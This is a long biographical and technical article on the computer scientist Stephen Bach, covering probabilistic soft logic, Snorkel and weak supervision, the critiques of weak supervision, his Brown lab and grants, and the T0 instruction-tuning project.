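# Stephen Bach: from probabilistic soft logic to the BATS lab at Brown University

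## Doctoral work at Maryland: combining logic and probability

Stephen H. Bach is a machine learning researcher and an associate professor of computer science at Brown University. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics at Georgetown University in 2010 and a doctorate at the University of Maryland, College Park, in 2015. From 2015 to 2018 he was a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford University, where he worked on Snorkel, a system for writing training labels as code. In 2018 he was a visiting scholar at Google, which adapted Snorkel as Snorkel DryBell, and he joined Brown as an assistant professor the same year. Bach's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) also lists a post as research scientist at Snorkel AI from 2019 and a named chair at Brown from 2025. His promotion to associate professor with tenure took effect on July 1, 2026, according to the Brown computer science department's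 notice *Stephen Bach Has Been Promoted To Associate Professor With Tenure* (2026).

A machine learning *model* is a formula with adjustable numbers that turns an input into a prediction. Training sets those numbers, usually from examples that each carry a *training label*, the correct answer for that example. A model that sorts scientific papers by topic might learn from a few thousand papers that people have already labeled. The simplest models classify each paper separately. But papers cite each other, and a genetics paper mostly cites other genetics papers, so a guess about one paper's topic is evidence about papers linked to it by citation, whose topics are also guesses. When data is linked, it helps to predict all the unknowns together. Researchers call this *structured prediction*, and they also use it for social networks, knowledge bases and images.

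Bach had meant to become an economist. As he told Brown CS in 2018, no economics course fitted his first-semester schedule at Georgetown, so he took a computer science class and got hooked. He did undergraduate research with Mark Maloof, and they published papers in 2008 and 2010 on concept drift, the problem that the pattern a model has learned may change over time. At Maryland he joined the group of Lise Getoor, who works on statistical relational learning, which builds probability models of things and the relationships between them.

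At Maryland, Bach was interested in one of the oldest debates in artificial intelligence, between logic and statistics. A logical rule can state a dependency in one line and apply it to everything in a database, but a strict rule allows no exceptions, and most rules about real data have them. Statistical models can handle exceptions and noise, but they need careful design for each new task. "We're great at symbolic reasoning but not at estimating uncertainty," Bach said of people in the 2018 interview, and he wanted to offer them the advantages of both logic and statistics. His dissertation on the subject won Maryland's Larry S. Davis Doctoral Dissertation Award.

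### From a rule to a probability model

The dissertation is about *probabilistic soft logic* (PSL), a language of weighted if-then rules whose statements can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. The standard reference is a journal article, Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2017), *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, which they submitted in December 2015, a few months into Bach's time at Stanford. One of its examples, with the weight changed, looks like this:

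```
2 : Advises(Prof, Student) && Department(Prof, Subject)
      -> Department(Student, Subject)
```

The rule means that a student tends to belong to the same department as the professor who advises them. Its weight, 2, sets the penalty for breaking it. A rule without a weight is a hard constraint and must always hold.

PSL then *grounds* the rule, substituting actual names for the placeholders in every possible way. Two professors, two students and two subjects give eight ground rules, all with the same weight. Each concrete statement in them, such as "Alexis advises David", becomes a variable between 0 and 1. Some of these values are known from the data, and the model predicts the rest.

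Ordinary "and", "or" and "not" make no sense for a statement that is 0.8 true, so PSL uses the operators of Łukasiewicz logic, a logic with a continuous range of truth values:

$$a \wedge b = \max\{a+b-1,\,0\}, \qquad a \vee b = \min\{a+b,\,1\}, \qquad \neg a = 1-a$$

When every value is 0 or 1, these operators agree with the Boolean ones. Suppose "Alexis advises David" has the value 0.9 and "Alexis is in statistics" has the value 0.8. The condition of the rule is then true to degree 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, and the rule is fully satisfied if "David is in statistics" has a value of at least 0.7. If that value is only 0.5, the rule falls short by 0.2, which is called its *distance to satisfaction*.

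The penalty is the weight times the distance, 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, or, if the user marks the rule as squared, the weight times the squared distance, 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. A penalty that stays flat at zero while the rule holds and climbs once it breaks is a *hinge loss*, after the shape of its graph. Adding up the penalties of all ground rules gives a total cost for any assignment of values, and the cost defines a probability model, the *hinge-loss Markov random field* (HL-MRF), which Bach had presented two years before finishing his doctorate in Bach, Huang and colleagues (2013), *Hinge-loss Markov Random Fields*:

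$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_j w_j \big(\max\{\ell_j(y,x),\,0\}\big)^{p_j}\Big), \qquad p_j \in \{1,2\}$$

Here $x$ stands for the known values, $y$ for the unknown ones, $w_j$ for the weight of ground rule $j$, and $\ell_j$ for a linear expression that is positive when the rule is broken. $Z$ makes the density integrate to one. The linear penalty of 0.4 above multiplies the density by $e^{-0.4}$, about 0.67, compared with an otherwise identical assignment in which the rule holds. Any assignment that breaks a hard constraint has density zero.

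Since $\ell_j$ can be any linear expression, a PSL program can also contain arithmetic rules. For example, a rule can require the category values of each paper to sum to 1, a constraint that classification tasks usually need.

The choice between linear and squared penalties can affect whether the option with stronger evidence gets the higher value. In an example from the 2017 article, two options exclude each other, so their values may sum to at most 1, but the evidence supports one at 0.9 and the other at 0.6. These add up to 1.5, so the values must fall short of the evidence by a total of at least 0.5. With linear penalties, the total penalty is 0.5 however the shortfall is divided. Every split from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.1 is optimal, including those that favor the option with weaker evidence. With squared penalties, two shortfalls of 0.25 give a total penalty of 0.125, while a single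 shortfall of 0.5 gives 0.25. The total is smallest when the shortfall is divided equally, so the only optimum is 0.65 for the better-supported option and 0.35 for the other.

### Finding the most probable values

To make a prediction, PSL computes the most probable values of all unknown variables together, which is called *MAP inference*. With Boolean rules this is NP-hard, which means that unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Three hundred true-or-false statements have more possible assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe. In an HL-MRF, the function to minimize is a sum of hinges over a continuous region. This sum is convex, like a bowl, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

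That gain would be worth little for yes-or-no questions without a known relation between the soft answer and the Boolean one. Much of the theory in Bach's dissertation, partly published earlier with Bert Huang and Getoor, concerns this relation. Computer scientists already had several ways to soften a hard logical problem. In 1994, Michel Goemans and David Williamson had shown how to approximate MAX SAT, the problem of satisfying as much weighted logic as possible, by solving an easier continuous problem and using its solution as the probabilities of setting each variable to true. Researchers in graphical models used *local consistency relaxation*, which tracks beliefs about single variables and small groups of variables and requires only that these agree locally. Others used Łukasiewicz logic to reason about vague quantities and did not think of themselves as approximating anything. Bach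 proved that for weighted if-then clauses with nonnegative weights, all three approaches lead to the same optimization problem.

Goemans and Williamson's approach guaranteed the quality of its solutions but relied on general-purpose solvers that slow down badly on large models, while local consistency relaxation had fast algorithms but no guarantee. The equivalence extends the guarantee to the fast algorithms, provided their soft solutions are rounded. If the soft solution gives a variable the value $\hat{y}$, rounding sets the variable to true with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat{y} + \tfrac{1}{4}$. On average, the resulting Boolean assignment satisfies at least 0.75 of the rule weight that the best possible assignment would, and a further procedure finds a single assignment at least that good.

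The 75% bound applies to the weight of satisfied rules, not to the share of predictions that are correct. Bach (2015) points out in his dissertation, *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, that the bound no longer applies once a model uses squared penalties, even where those give better predictions. Rules of other logical forms can be rewritten as clauses, but this can add a constant to the weights, and the bound gets looser as the constant grows.

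Rounding also did well in practice. Bach tested it on 25 artificial social networks, the largest with about 50,000 users and over a million clauses, in which some links favored agreement between users and others favored disagreement. Rounding the HL-MRF solution always gave a better Boolean assignment than MPLP, a leading algorithm for the same relaxation, and took about a minute on the largest problems. The mixture of links makes these networks hard, and Bach notes that MPLP did relatively better when agreeing links far outnumbered the others.

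The speed comes from an algorithm called ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), which splits one large optimization into many small ones. Bach adapted it to these models with Broecheler, Getoor and Dianne O'Leary in a 2012 paper. Each ground rule gets its own private copies of the few variables it mentions. The algorithm then repeats a short cycle:

1. For each rule, it finds the values of the private copies that best trade off the rule's penalty against staying close to the shared values. A formula gives the answer directly, after a check of which side of the hinge the solution lies on.
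2. It resets each shared variable to the average of its copies, with a correction for past disagreement, and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1.
3. It raises the price of disagreement wherever copies and shared values still differ.

The values converge to the true optimum, and the small problems are independent, so many processors can work on them at once. Bach and colleagues timed ADMM on artificial social networks against the interior-point solver in MOSEK, a commercial optimization package. The largest network had about 397,000 penalties and constraints. MOSEK took about 2,200 seconds to solve it and ADMM about 70, each on one thread. With squared penalties, MOSEK could solve only the three smallest networks and took around six hours on the biggest of those, while ADMM still took about 70 seconds on the largest network of all. ADMM's solutions were 0.2% to 0.4% worse than MOSEK's,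 which is a small loss for most predictions.

### Accuracy and speed against discrete models

To check whether the softened model predicted worse, Bach and colleagues compared it with its natural rival, Markov logic, an older language that also attaches weights to logical rules but keeps every statement strictly true or false. They gave both kinds of model the same rules and used three data sets. For Cora (2,708 scientific papers) and Citeseer (3,312), the task is to classify papers by topic using citations. The third data set is a sample of 2,000 users of the review site Epinions, where the task is to predict who trusts whom. The measure there is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen trusting link above a distrusting one. The table shows each model's best score across three training methods, with squared penalties for the HL-MRF, and the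 average time for one round of inference.

| Data set and measure | HL-MRF score | Discrete score | HL-MRF time | Discrete time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, accuracy | 0.729 | 0.715 | 0.42 s | 110.96 s |
| Cora, accuracy | 0.818 | 0.797 | 0.70 s | 184.32 s |
| Epinions, area under ROC curve | 0.832 | 0.795 | 0.32 s | 212.36 s |

The differences in score are statistically significant but small. On a separate measure of how well the models identify the rare cases of distrust, the two were statistically tied, at 0.482 and 0.441. Their running times differ by a factor of roughly 260 to 660. The discrete model made its predictions by random sampling, for 2,500 rounds on the citation data and 5,000 on Epinions, so its time depends directly on the number of rounds the experimenters chose. (The sampling method is given as MC-SAT in the dissertation and as Gibbs sampling in the article, but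 the results are identical.) Fewer rounds would have narrowed the time gap but probably would not have closed it.

HL-MRFs had more mixed results against methods built for a particular task. Bayesian probabilistic matrix factorization, a specialized statistical method, predicted joke ratings with the lowest error, although its lead over the best HL-MRF was not significant on one of two measures. HL-MRFs had the lowest pixel error in three of four settings when filling in the missing half of a photographed face. In the fourth, a deep model called a sum-product network had clearly lower error (918 against 1,226). Bach and colleagues concede that the HL-MRFs filled in the bottom half of a face with blurry shapes of about the right brightness, which improves the pixel score more than the quality of the picture.

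### What came before Bach and what he added

PSL predates Bach's work. Its initials and much of its machinery come from Bröcheler, Mihalkova and Getoor (2012), *Probabilistic Similarity Logic*, a 2010 conference paper that they posted online two years later. (Bröcheler spells his name Broecheler in later papers.) They wanted to reason about how similar things are, for example to match the concepts of two databases with different vocabularies. Their language already had weighted soft rules, the Łukasiewicz operators, a distance from satisfaction and a probability that falls exponentially as that distance grows. Inference was already a convex problem, which they solved with a standard type of solver.

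Bach calls this work the predecessor of probabilistic soft logic, and in his acknowledgments he thanks Broecheler for mentoring him. He and his coauthors made the approach more general and scalable. The older language started from logical rules about similarity, while HL-MRFs accept any linear hinge and let users choose a linear or squared penalty for each rule. The arithmetic rules, the proof that ties the soft problem to Boolean inference, and the ADMM algorithm all date from his years at Maryland. He also developed *paired-dual learning* there, a way to train models that contain unlabeled variables, such as how trusting a person is. It adjusts the rule weights while inference is still running, and in Bach's tests it reached accurate models in as little as a tenth of the time older methods took. He credits Huang as an equal contributor to it.

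### Limits and later development

The most obvious limit is that somebody has to write the rules. Training sets the weights, so it can reduce the influence of a bad rule, but it cannot add a missing one. The trust experiment, for instance, used sixteen rules drawn from a sociological theory about which triangles of friends and enemies are stable. Bach and colleagues write that existing methods for discovering rules in data, most of them made for Markov logic, "can all be extended" to PSL. That is plausible because the languages are so similar, but the experiments in the article learn only weights.

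Soft truth values can also be hard to interpret. If the model gives "David is in statistics" the value 0.65, that number is one coordinate of the most probable overall state, and not necessarily a 65% probability. Depending on the model, it may serve as odds for rounding, a confidence score for ranking, or a plain quantity such as the brightness of a pixel. Bach calls himself "agnostic" on the question and leaves the interpretation to the application. These values are good enough for ranking links or picking the most likely category, but finding the actual probability that a value lies in a certain range requires a different computation, which the 2017 article leaves to future work.

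Despite these limits, other researchers used PSL, and the article cites applications to drug interactions, automobile traffic, recommender systems and the prediction of student outcomes in online courses. The larger change since then has been to connect the rules to neural networks. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) presents NeuPSL, which extends PSL in this way and trains the network and the rule weights together. This training requires gradients, which measure how the output of inference changes when a parameter changes slightly, so NeuPSL recasts inference as a quadratic optimization problem for which these gradients exist. In *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, De Raedt (2024) describes the same pattern across the field as logic plus probability plus neural networks, with many similarities to the older relational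 work from which PSL came. Bach had moved on by then; the latest articles on this work in his curriculum vitae are from 2017, when he was already at Stanford and working on a different way for people to put what they know into a model.

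## Stanford and Google: writing training labels as code

In a PSL program, a person's rules are part of the model and shape every prediction. Snorkel, which Bach worked on under Christopher Ré at Stanford, instead uses people's rules to label the training data for an ordinary neural network, which then makes the predictions. Snorkel was meant to reduce the cost of labeling. Neural networks had removed much of the labor of designing a model, but they often needed tens of thousands of labeled examples, and only experts can label medical records or scientific papers. If the definition of a category changes halfway through a project, the experts have to start labeling again.

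*Weak supervision* means training a model on cheap, noisy labels instead of hand-made ones. Researchers had often used a single source of labels, for example by matching sentences against a database of known facts. Snorkel combines many overlapping and conflicting sources. Alexander Ratner is the first author of the main Snorkel papers and Bach is the second, followed by Henry Ehrenberg, Jason Fries, Sen Wu and Ré. The underlying theory, *data programming*, comes from a 2016 paper by Ratner, Ré and others that Bach did not coauthor. Bach led the work on sources that depend on each other, and later the study at Google.

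### From votes to labels

Users of Snorkel begin by writing *labeling functions*, short programs that look at an example and give a label or abstain. Suppose the task is to find sentences in which a chemical causes a disease. This function is a simplified version of one in Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), *Snorkel*:

```
def causes(x):
    if "causes" in x.words_between:
        return x.chemical_comes_first   # True or False
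    return None                         # abstain
```

Other functions might look the pair up in a database or apply an existing classifier. Running $n$ functions on $m$ unlabeled examples gives a table of votes $\Lambda$, with one row per example and one column per function.

The second stage is the *label model*, which estimates how reliable each function is and combines the votes. With the true labels $Y$ in hand, one could simply count each function's mistakes. Snorkel has no true labels for the training data, so it treats them as hidden variables in a probability model:

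$$p_w(\Lambda,Y)=\frac{1}{Z_w}\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w^\top\phi_i(\Lambda,y_i)\Big)$$

The vector $\phi_i$ records which functions voted on example $i$, which votes match the true label $y_i$, and which pairs of functions with a suspected connection gave the same output. The weights $w$ express how strongly each of these facts counts, and a function with a high accuracy weight is usually right. To fit the weights, Snorkel maximizes the *marginal likelihood* of the votes, which means that it adds up the probability over all possible true labels:

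$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\;-\log\sum_{Y}p_w(\Lambda,Y)$$

Agreement between the functions carries the necessary information. Take three functions that never abstain, make independent errors, and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, whatever the true label. The first agrees with each of the others on 58% of examples, and those two agree with each other on 52%. Only one set of better-than-chance accuracies produces these three rates, and anyone can count agreements without knowing a single true label. (The mirror image, 10%, 40% and 40%, fits equally well, so the method has to assume that the functions are better than guessing overall.)

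Now suppose the three functions vote yes, no and no on a new example. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=\frac{0.9\times0.4\times0.4}{0.1\times0.6\times0.6}=\frac{0.144}{0.036}=4$$

The label is therefore 80% yes, although the majority voted no.

In the third stage, a final model $h_\theta$ learns from these probabilistic labels $\tilde y_i$ by minimizing its expected loss:

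$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tilde y_i}\big[\ell(h_\theta(x_i),y)\big]$$

For the example above, this is 0.8 times the loss if the answer is yes plus 0.2 times the loss if it is no. The final model sees the whole text, so it can pick up clues that no labeling function mentions. In the longer journal version, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2019), *Snorkel*, the authors describe a sentence about muscle weakness after a dose of magnesium on which all 33 of their functions abstained. The trained network still recognized it as a case of a chemical causing a disease. More unlabeled text also helped: on medical records, going from 100 to 50,000 documents raised the F1 score by 8.1 points without any new functions. (F1 balances the errors of missing cases and of raising false alarms.)

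### Functions that copy each other

The calculation above multiplies the accuracies together, which is valid only if the functions make their errors independently. In practice, people write several variants of the same search pattern or consult overlapping databases, so their functions can make the same errors. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme case with ten functions. Five always vote identically and are right 50% of the time. The other five are independent and 99% accurate. A label model that assumes independence estimates that the five identical functions are 100% accurate and the other five are 50% accurate.

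The model fails because it infers accuracy from agreement. Five independent functions could agree on every example only if all of them were perfect, and the good functions, which are wrong 1% of the time, agree slightly less often than the copies. Once the model uses the copies' vote as the correct label, the good functions match that label only half the time.

One remedy is to tell the label model which functions are connected, but users seldom know, and the answer changes whenever they edit a function. Bach, He and colleagues (2017), in *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data*, found a way to detect the connections from the votes alone. For each function $j$, their method looks for the weights that best predict its votes from everyone else's:

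$$\arg\min_\theta\;-\log p_\theta(\Lambda_j\mid\Lambda_{\setminus j})+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so the method keeps a connection only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. It then adds those connections to the label model. Because the method handles one function at a time, the only unknowns are that function's vote and the true label, so it can compute each step exactly instead of estimating it from random samples.

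With 100 functions and 10,000 examples, selecting the correlated pairs takes 15 seconds, plus the time to fit the label model. Fitting a model with every possible correlation takes roughly 45 minutes. In simulations, the new method also picked a quarter as many spurious connections. On three real tasks, it raised F1 by an average of 1.5 points over a label model that assumes independence. The largest gain, 2.6 points, was for a disease-tagging project with 233 functions, many of which searched the same branches of a medical vocabulary. A project with 12 functions gained 0.6 points. Bach and colleagues also added copies of a random function to a real project. With each copy, the model that assumes independence assigned more confidence to the random labels, while in the corrected model the copies did not outweigh the real functions.

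In simulations reported in *Inferring Generative Model Structure with Static Analysis* (2017), the method recovered a connection between two functions from little data but did poorly with connections among larger groups. Coral, a rival method that analyzes the functions' code, did better on the larger groups.

### How well Snorkel worked

Ratner and colleagues tested Snorkel on six tasks, some with the US Department of Veterans Affairs and the Food and Drug Administration. For the four text tasks, they compared it with older heuristics, mostly labels from a single database. Four tasks also had large hand-labeled training sets for comparison. Scores in the table are F1 unless marked otherwise.

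| Task | Older heuristics | Snorkel | Hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions in papers | 17.6 | 54.1 | – |
| Pain reports in medical records | 72.2 | 81.4 | – |
| Chemicals causing diseases | 29.4 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in the news | 15.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Abnormal lung X-rays (area under ROC curve) | – | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Sentiment of weather tweets (accuracy) | – | 65.6 | 68.8 |

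The headline gain of 132% over heuristics is the average of four relative improvements, which range from 13% to 252%. The two largest come from tasks where the older labels were nearly useless, so a typical project with decent heuristics would probably gain much less. The average gap of 3.60% to hand labels is also relative but varies less, from zero to about 5.5%.

The label model improved label accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. On the chemical reactions, estimating the functions' accuracies improved the labels by only 0.1 percentage points over a simple majority vote, compared with 2.8 to 7.0 points on four other tasks. In theory, the two methods converge when examples get very few votes or a great many. If most examples get at most one vote, there are few conflicts to settle, and if they get a great many votes from functions that are right more often than not, the majority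 is almost always right. Snorkel therefore estimates the possible gain in advance and skips the modeling when it is too small. But label accuracy can be a poor guide when positive cases are rare, as they are among the chemical reactions (4%). On that task, the final model still scored 5.5 F1 points higher with the label model's output than with an unweighted average of the votes.

Fifteen researchers also took part in a user study of Snorkel, held as a two-day workshop. All of them could program in Python, but many had little experience with machine learning. On the first day, they spent seven hours learning Snorkel and writing functions to find married couples in news articles. Their results were compared with those of models trained on 2,500 crowdsourced labels, about seven hours of work at ten seconds per label. The 14 participants with reported results averaged an F1 score of 30.4, against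 20.9 for the hand-labeled models, a gain of 45.5%. Eight of them matched or beat hand labeling, and their functions were typically two lines long.

The claim that they built models 2.8 times faster comes from comparing those seven hours of labeling with the 2.5 hours set aside for writing functions. It leaves out the teaching time, which brings the two sides to about the same total. Leaving it out is reasonable for someone who will use Snorkel repeatedly, but not for a beginner doing a single project. The 45.5% gain is also somewhat sensitive to the sample of hand labels. With 55 random sets instead of 15, the hand-labeled average rises to 22.5 and the gain falls to 35%.

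### Snorkel DryBell at Google

In one of the six tasks, the functions for labeling X-rays used the radiologists' written reports, but the final model received only the images. The information used to produce labels therefore need not be available when the model makes predictions. This became central during Bach's visit to Google. He is the first author of *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), written with nine people at Google and three at Stanford. Ratner and Xia (2019), in *Harnessing Organizational Knowledge for Machine Learning*, call DryBell "an experimental internal system".

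A company like Google already has many classifiers, databases and statistics that are relevant to a new task. Many are too slow, too expensive or too private to consult for every decision a live product makes, so DryBell uses them offline. To find content about celebrities, for instance, a function can run a computationally demanding language-processing model and label any page that mentions no person as "not about celebrities". The final model then learns to reproduce the combined labels from signals that take little computation and are available in production. Only this model is deployed.

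Bach and colleagues tried this on three tasks:

- To detect a certain topic, a developer wrote ten functions and applied them to 684,000 items. The resulting classifier matched one trained on about 80,000 hand labels, and came within 4.6 F1 points of one trained on 175,000.
- For mentions of certain products, eight functions labeled 6.5 million items and matched about 12,000 hand labels. Google had just widened the category to include accessories, so all the old negative labels needed checking again.
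- To flag certain events in real time, DryBell combined 140 existing sources. The final model found 58% more events than the same network trained on an unweighted combination, and the events it found were 4.5% better on an internal quality measure.

The baseline for events was easy to beat. It combined the sources with a logical OR, which counts an example as an event if any source says so, and the resulting model's predictions were almost all near-certain. On the other two tasks, the baseline was an equal-weight average of the votes, and the label model improved F1 by only 7.7% and 1.9%. The label model also assumed that all functions were independent, which is risky with 140 sources from one company, and did not use Bach's earlier method for finding correlations.

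The paper's 52% gain is the average improvement from adding the slow and private sources to pattern-matching rules that could run in production. The gain was 36.4% for topics and 68.2% for products. With the rules alone, both classifiers did worse than a model trained on the available hand labels. The 52% gain is good evidence that knowledge can pass from offline sources to a deployable model, but it does not compare weak supervision with hand labeling. Compared with the model trained on hand labels, DryBell's gains were 17.5% for topics and 5.2% for products.

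The developers used about 11,000 hand-labeled items for topics and 14,000 for products while writing functions and tuning the final models. The product set is larger than the 12,000 labels that DryBell is supposed to have replaced. A classifier trained directly on the 14,000 product labels did worse than DryBell, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 12,000 unless the two sets of labels differed in some way. Outsiders cannot check, because the data are proprietary and the paper gives most scores only relative to a baseline. The people who built the system also ran all the tests.

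### A few clean labels instead

When he moved to Brown, Bach told Brown CS that he wanted to keep working on Snorkel and to spend time validating its applications. Snorkel AI's profile of him lists him as an applied research scientist and an advisor to the company, and describes him as a "core contributor" to Snorkel. He therefore has a professional interest in the method, which makes tests by other groups especially important.

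The most damaging criticism came from Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*. They noticed that weak supervision research still commonly relied on clean labels to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. On eight standard English data sets, they compared five methods for training on weak labels with training directly on the clean labels. Ten clean labels per class were usually enough to match or beat COSINE, one of the best weak supervision methods, though COSINE still won when there were fewer than five. For finding names in text, the break-even point was at most 50 sentences on one data set and about 400 on the other.

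Combining weak and clean labels did not help much either. On six of the eight data sets, a model trained first on weak labels and then on 50 clean ones per class was less than 1% better than one trained on the clean labels alone. Without any clean labels, none of the five methods clearly improved on the weak labels. Zhu and colleagues add that labeling functions take effort too, since whoever writes them has to know both the subject and how to program.

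Much of this applies to Snorkel, whose developers also tuned their final models on labeled development sets of 63 to 2,796 examples. But the critique depends on newer technology. Zhu and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, which needs only a few examples of a new task. The text models in the Snorkel experiments were an older type of network without that pretraining, and in the user study 2,500 hand labels gave them an F1 of only about 21. The 2023 results therefore show that Snorkel's advantage shrank once good pretrained models were available, not that its 2017 gains were illusory. Zhu and colleagues did not test languages without such models, or weak labels that come from prompting a language model, an approach Bach's group at Brown pursued.

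Zhang, Cai and colleagues replied to this critique in *Stronger Than You Think* (2025). They reproduced its result on the old data sets, where fewer than 200 clean labels were enough to match weak supervision on four of six tasks. They argued that those tasks were too easy, with few classes and little need for expertise, and assembled harder ones. On two of these, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and product reviews into 31, matching weak supervision took more than 1,000 clean labels. For spotting unfair clauses in terms of service, training on all 200 available clean labels gave an F1 of 0.347, compared with 0.582 when the model also learned from weak labels. On a task about chemicals and proteins, rewriting the labeling functions with advice from a neuroscience student raised the number of clean labels needed to match weak supervision from about 800 to 1,600.

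The two papers' findings are closer than their titles suggest. With 77 classes, 1,000 labels is about 13 per class, not far from the ten that Zhu and colleagues found sufficient on simpler tasks. But a project's labeling cost depends on the total number of labels and who has to make them, and 200 labels that require legal judgment may cost more than 1,000 labels for bank questions.

The reply was less favorable to Snorkel's own label model. Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of combining the votes, and a simple majority vote and a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 did best. Snorkel's model was usually close behind. The fourth method, FlyingSquid, did barely better on the unfair clauses than using the clean labels alone. On these tasks, most of the benefit came from having the functions' labels, and estimating each function's reliability added little or nothing.

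## The BATS lab at Brown: people, funding and teaching models with fewer labels

When Bach arrived at Brown in the fall of 2018, only companies and individuals who could pay for large labeled data sets had full use of machine learning. He hoped to democratize the field by automating the labeling, for uses such as health care and spam filtering, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *New CS prof starts machine learning lab* (2018). On his homepage, he has since described a broader aim, measuring progress by how much less effort people need to get computers to do what they want, especially specialists who are not computer scientists. He took up the Eliot Horowitz chair on July 1, 2025, as Brown CS announced in *Stephen Bach And Srinath Sridhar Receive Named Chairs* (2025), and received tenure exactly a year later.

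His research group is called BATS, for "Bach's Awesome Team of Students", a style of name he borrowed from older groups such as LINQS, Getoor's lab. He teaches the introductory machine learning class each spring and a fall seminar on learning with limited labeled data, the subject of his research. The introductory class had grown from 51 students in 2013 to more than 250 by the time he took it over.

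Nihal Nayak and Peilin Yu finished their doctorates with Bach in 2025. Nayak then took a postdoctoral position at Harvard, and Yu joined Apple. Cristina Menghini, a postdoctoral researcher in the group, left for Scale AI in 2024. At least six students who worked with Bach as undergraduates later started doctorates elsewhere, including Dylan Sam at Carnegie Mellon and Avi Trost at Wisconsin. In September 2025 the group had seven doctoral students, three of them co-advised with other professors. In June 2026 Bach's homepage also listed four master's and undergraduate students.

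Brown paid for the lab's first year, and after that Bach needed outside grants. These are the main ones in Bach's curriculum vitae, with his estimate of the share that he uses:

| Project | Funder and total | Bach's role | His share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning with fewer labels | DARPA, $2.8 million | Co-investigator | 50% | 2019–2023 |
| Interference in radio astronomy data | NSF, $620,016 | Lead | 70% | 2022–2026 |
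| Language models for climate literature | NSF, $660,984 | Lead | 90% | 2024–2027 |
| ARIA, an institute for research on AI assistants | NSF, $20 million | Senior personnel | 3% | 2025–2030 |

DARPA is the US military's research agency, and NSF is the National Science Foundation. ARIA, which Ellie Pavlick leads, has by far the largest budget, but Bach's share is about $600,000, roughly what he receives from the climate grant. The DARPA program aimed to cut the number of labels a model needs by a factor of a million. Michael Littman led the Brown project, whose title is abbreviated TAGLETS. The lab gave the same name to a system that searches existing data sets for examples related to a new task, trains several models on them and merges the models into one classifier. Top Piriyakulkij, then an undergraduate, was the first author of the TAGLETS paper.

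### T0: learning from many prompted tasks

While the DARPA project was running, language models provided another way to use fewer labels. A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a large enough model can also do *zero-shot learning*, which means performing a task without having seen labeled examples of it, given only a *prompt* (an instruction or question in ordinary language). One explanation was that web text implicitly contains many tasks, such as pages of trivia questions followed by their answers. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) tested whether a much smaller model could learn to do this if it was explicitly trained on many tasks phrased as prompts. This kind of training is now called *instruction tuning*.

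The work was part of BigScience, a year-long open collaboration of about 600 researchers that Thomas Wolf of the company Hugging Face started. Bach was one of four joint first authors, with Victor Sanh, Albert Webson and Colin Raffel. Raffel proposed the research direction and trained the models. Bach led the collection of prompts and developed the tool and guidelines for writing them. He and Sanh ran the working group.

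Bach and Sanh are also the joint first authors of *PromptSource* (2022), the paper on the tool. A data set usually stores each example as a set of fields, such as two sentences and a code for whether the second follows from the first. A PromptSource template turns the fields into text:

```
Suppose that {{premise}} Does it follow that {{hypothesis}}? ||| {{answer}}
```

The text before the bars becomes the prompt, and the text after them is the response the model should learn. Volunteers wrote several differently worded templates for each data set, and reviewers checked them. Each prompt had to make the task clear to a fluent English speaker who had never seen it. By the time of the T0 paper, 36 contributors had written 2,073 prompts for 177 data sets.

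The team trained T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on part of this collection and named the result T0. They left out four types of task, including judging whether one sentence follows from another and working out who a pronoun refers to. On 11 data sets from these unseen types, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine, although GPT-3 was about 16 times larger. One of the two exceptions, HellaSwag, tests whether a model can pick the most plausible ending to a short text. T0 scored only 34% when the prompt included an instruction, but 58% when it just had to continue the text.

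The comparison somewhat favored GPT-3, because its published scores came from one prompt per data set, while T0's were medians over all available prompts. When Webson and colleagues tested GPT-3 with ten prompts on one of the data sets, the prompt from the original GPT-3 paper gave 59% accuracy and the other nine gave a median of 53%, close to guessing. Training T0 on an average of 5.7 prompts per data set instead of one raised its median score on 8 of the 11 data sets and narrowed the gap between wordings on 7. Training on more data sets also raised the scores, but did not reliably make the model less sensitive to wording.

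A Google team had independently reached much the same result with a 137-billion-parameter model called FLAN. But Google found that training an 8-billion-parameter model on prompted tasks made it worse at unseen tasks, whereas the T0 team saw gains even at 3 billion parameters. The T0 team suggested that T5's different pretraining or their own more varied prompts could explain the difference, but did not test either idea.

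Instruction tuning is now a routine step in building language models, and newer models have long outperformed T0. Bach's group later used both the project's prompt collection and T0++, a version of the model trained on more data sets.

### Prompts as labeling functions

Labeling functions in Snorkel were pieces of code. Code can easily look for the words "check out" in a spam comment, but it cannot list every way of asking a reader to do something. In *Language Models in the Loop*, Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) replaced the code with questions to a language model. Bach, the last author, took part as an advisor to Snorkel AI. One of their functions asks the model whether the commenter is asking the reader to do something. "Yes" counts as a vote for spam, while "no" counts as an abstention because plenty of spam contains no request. The rest works as in Snorkel, with the smaller RoBERTa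 as the final model.

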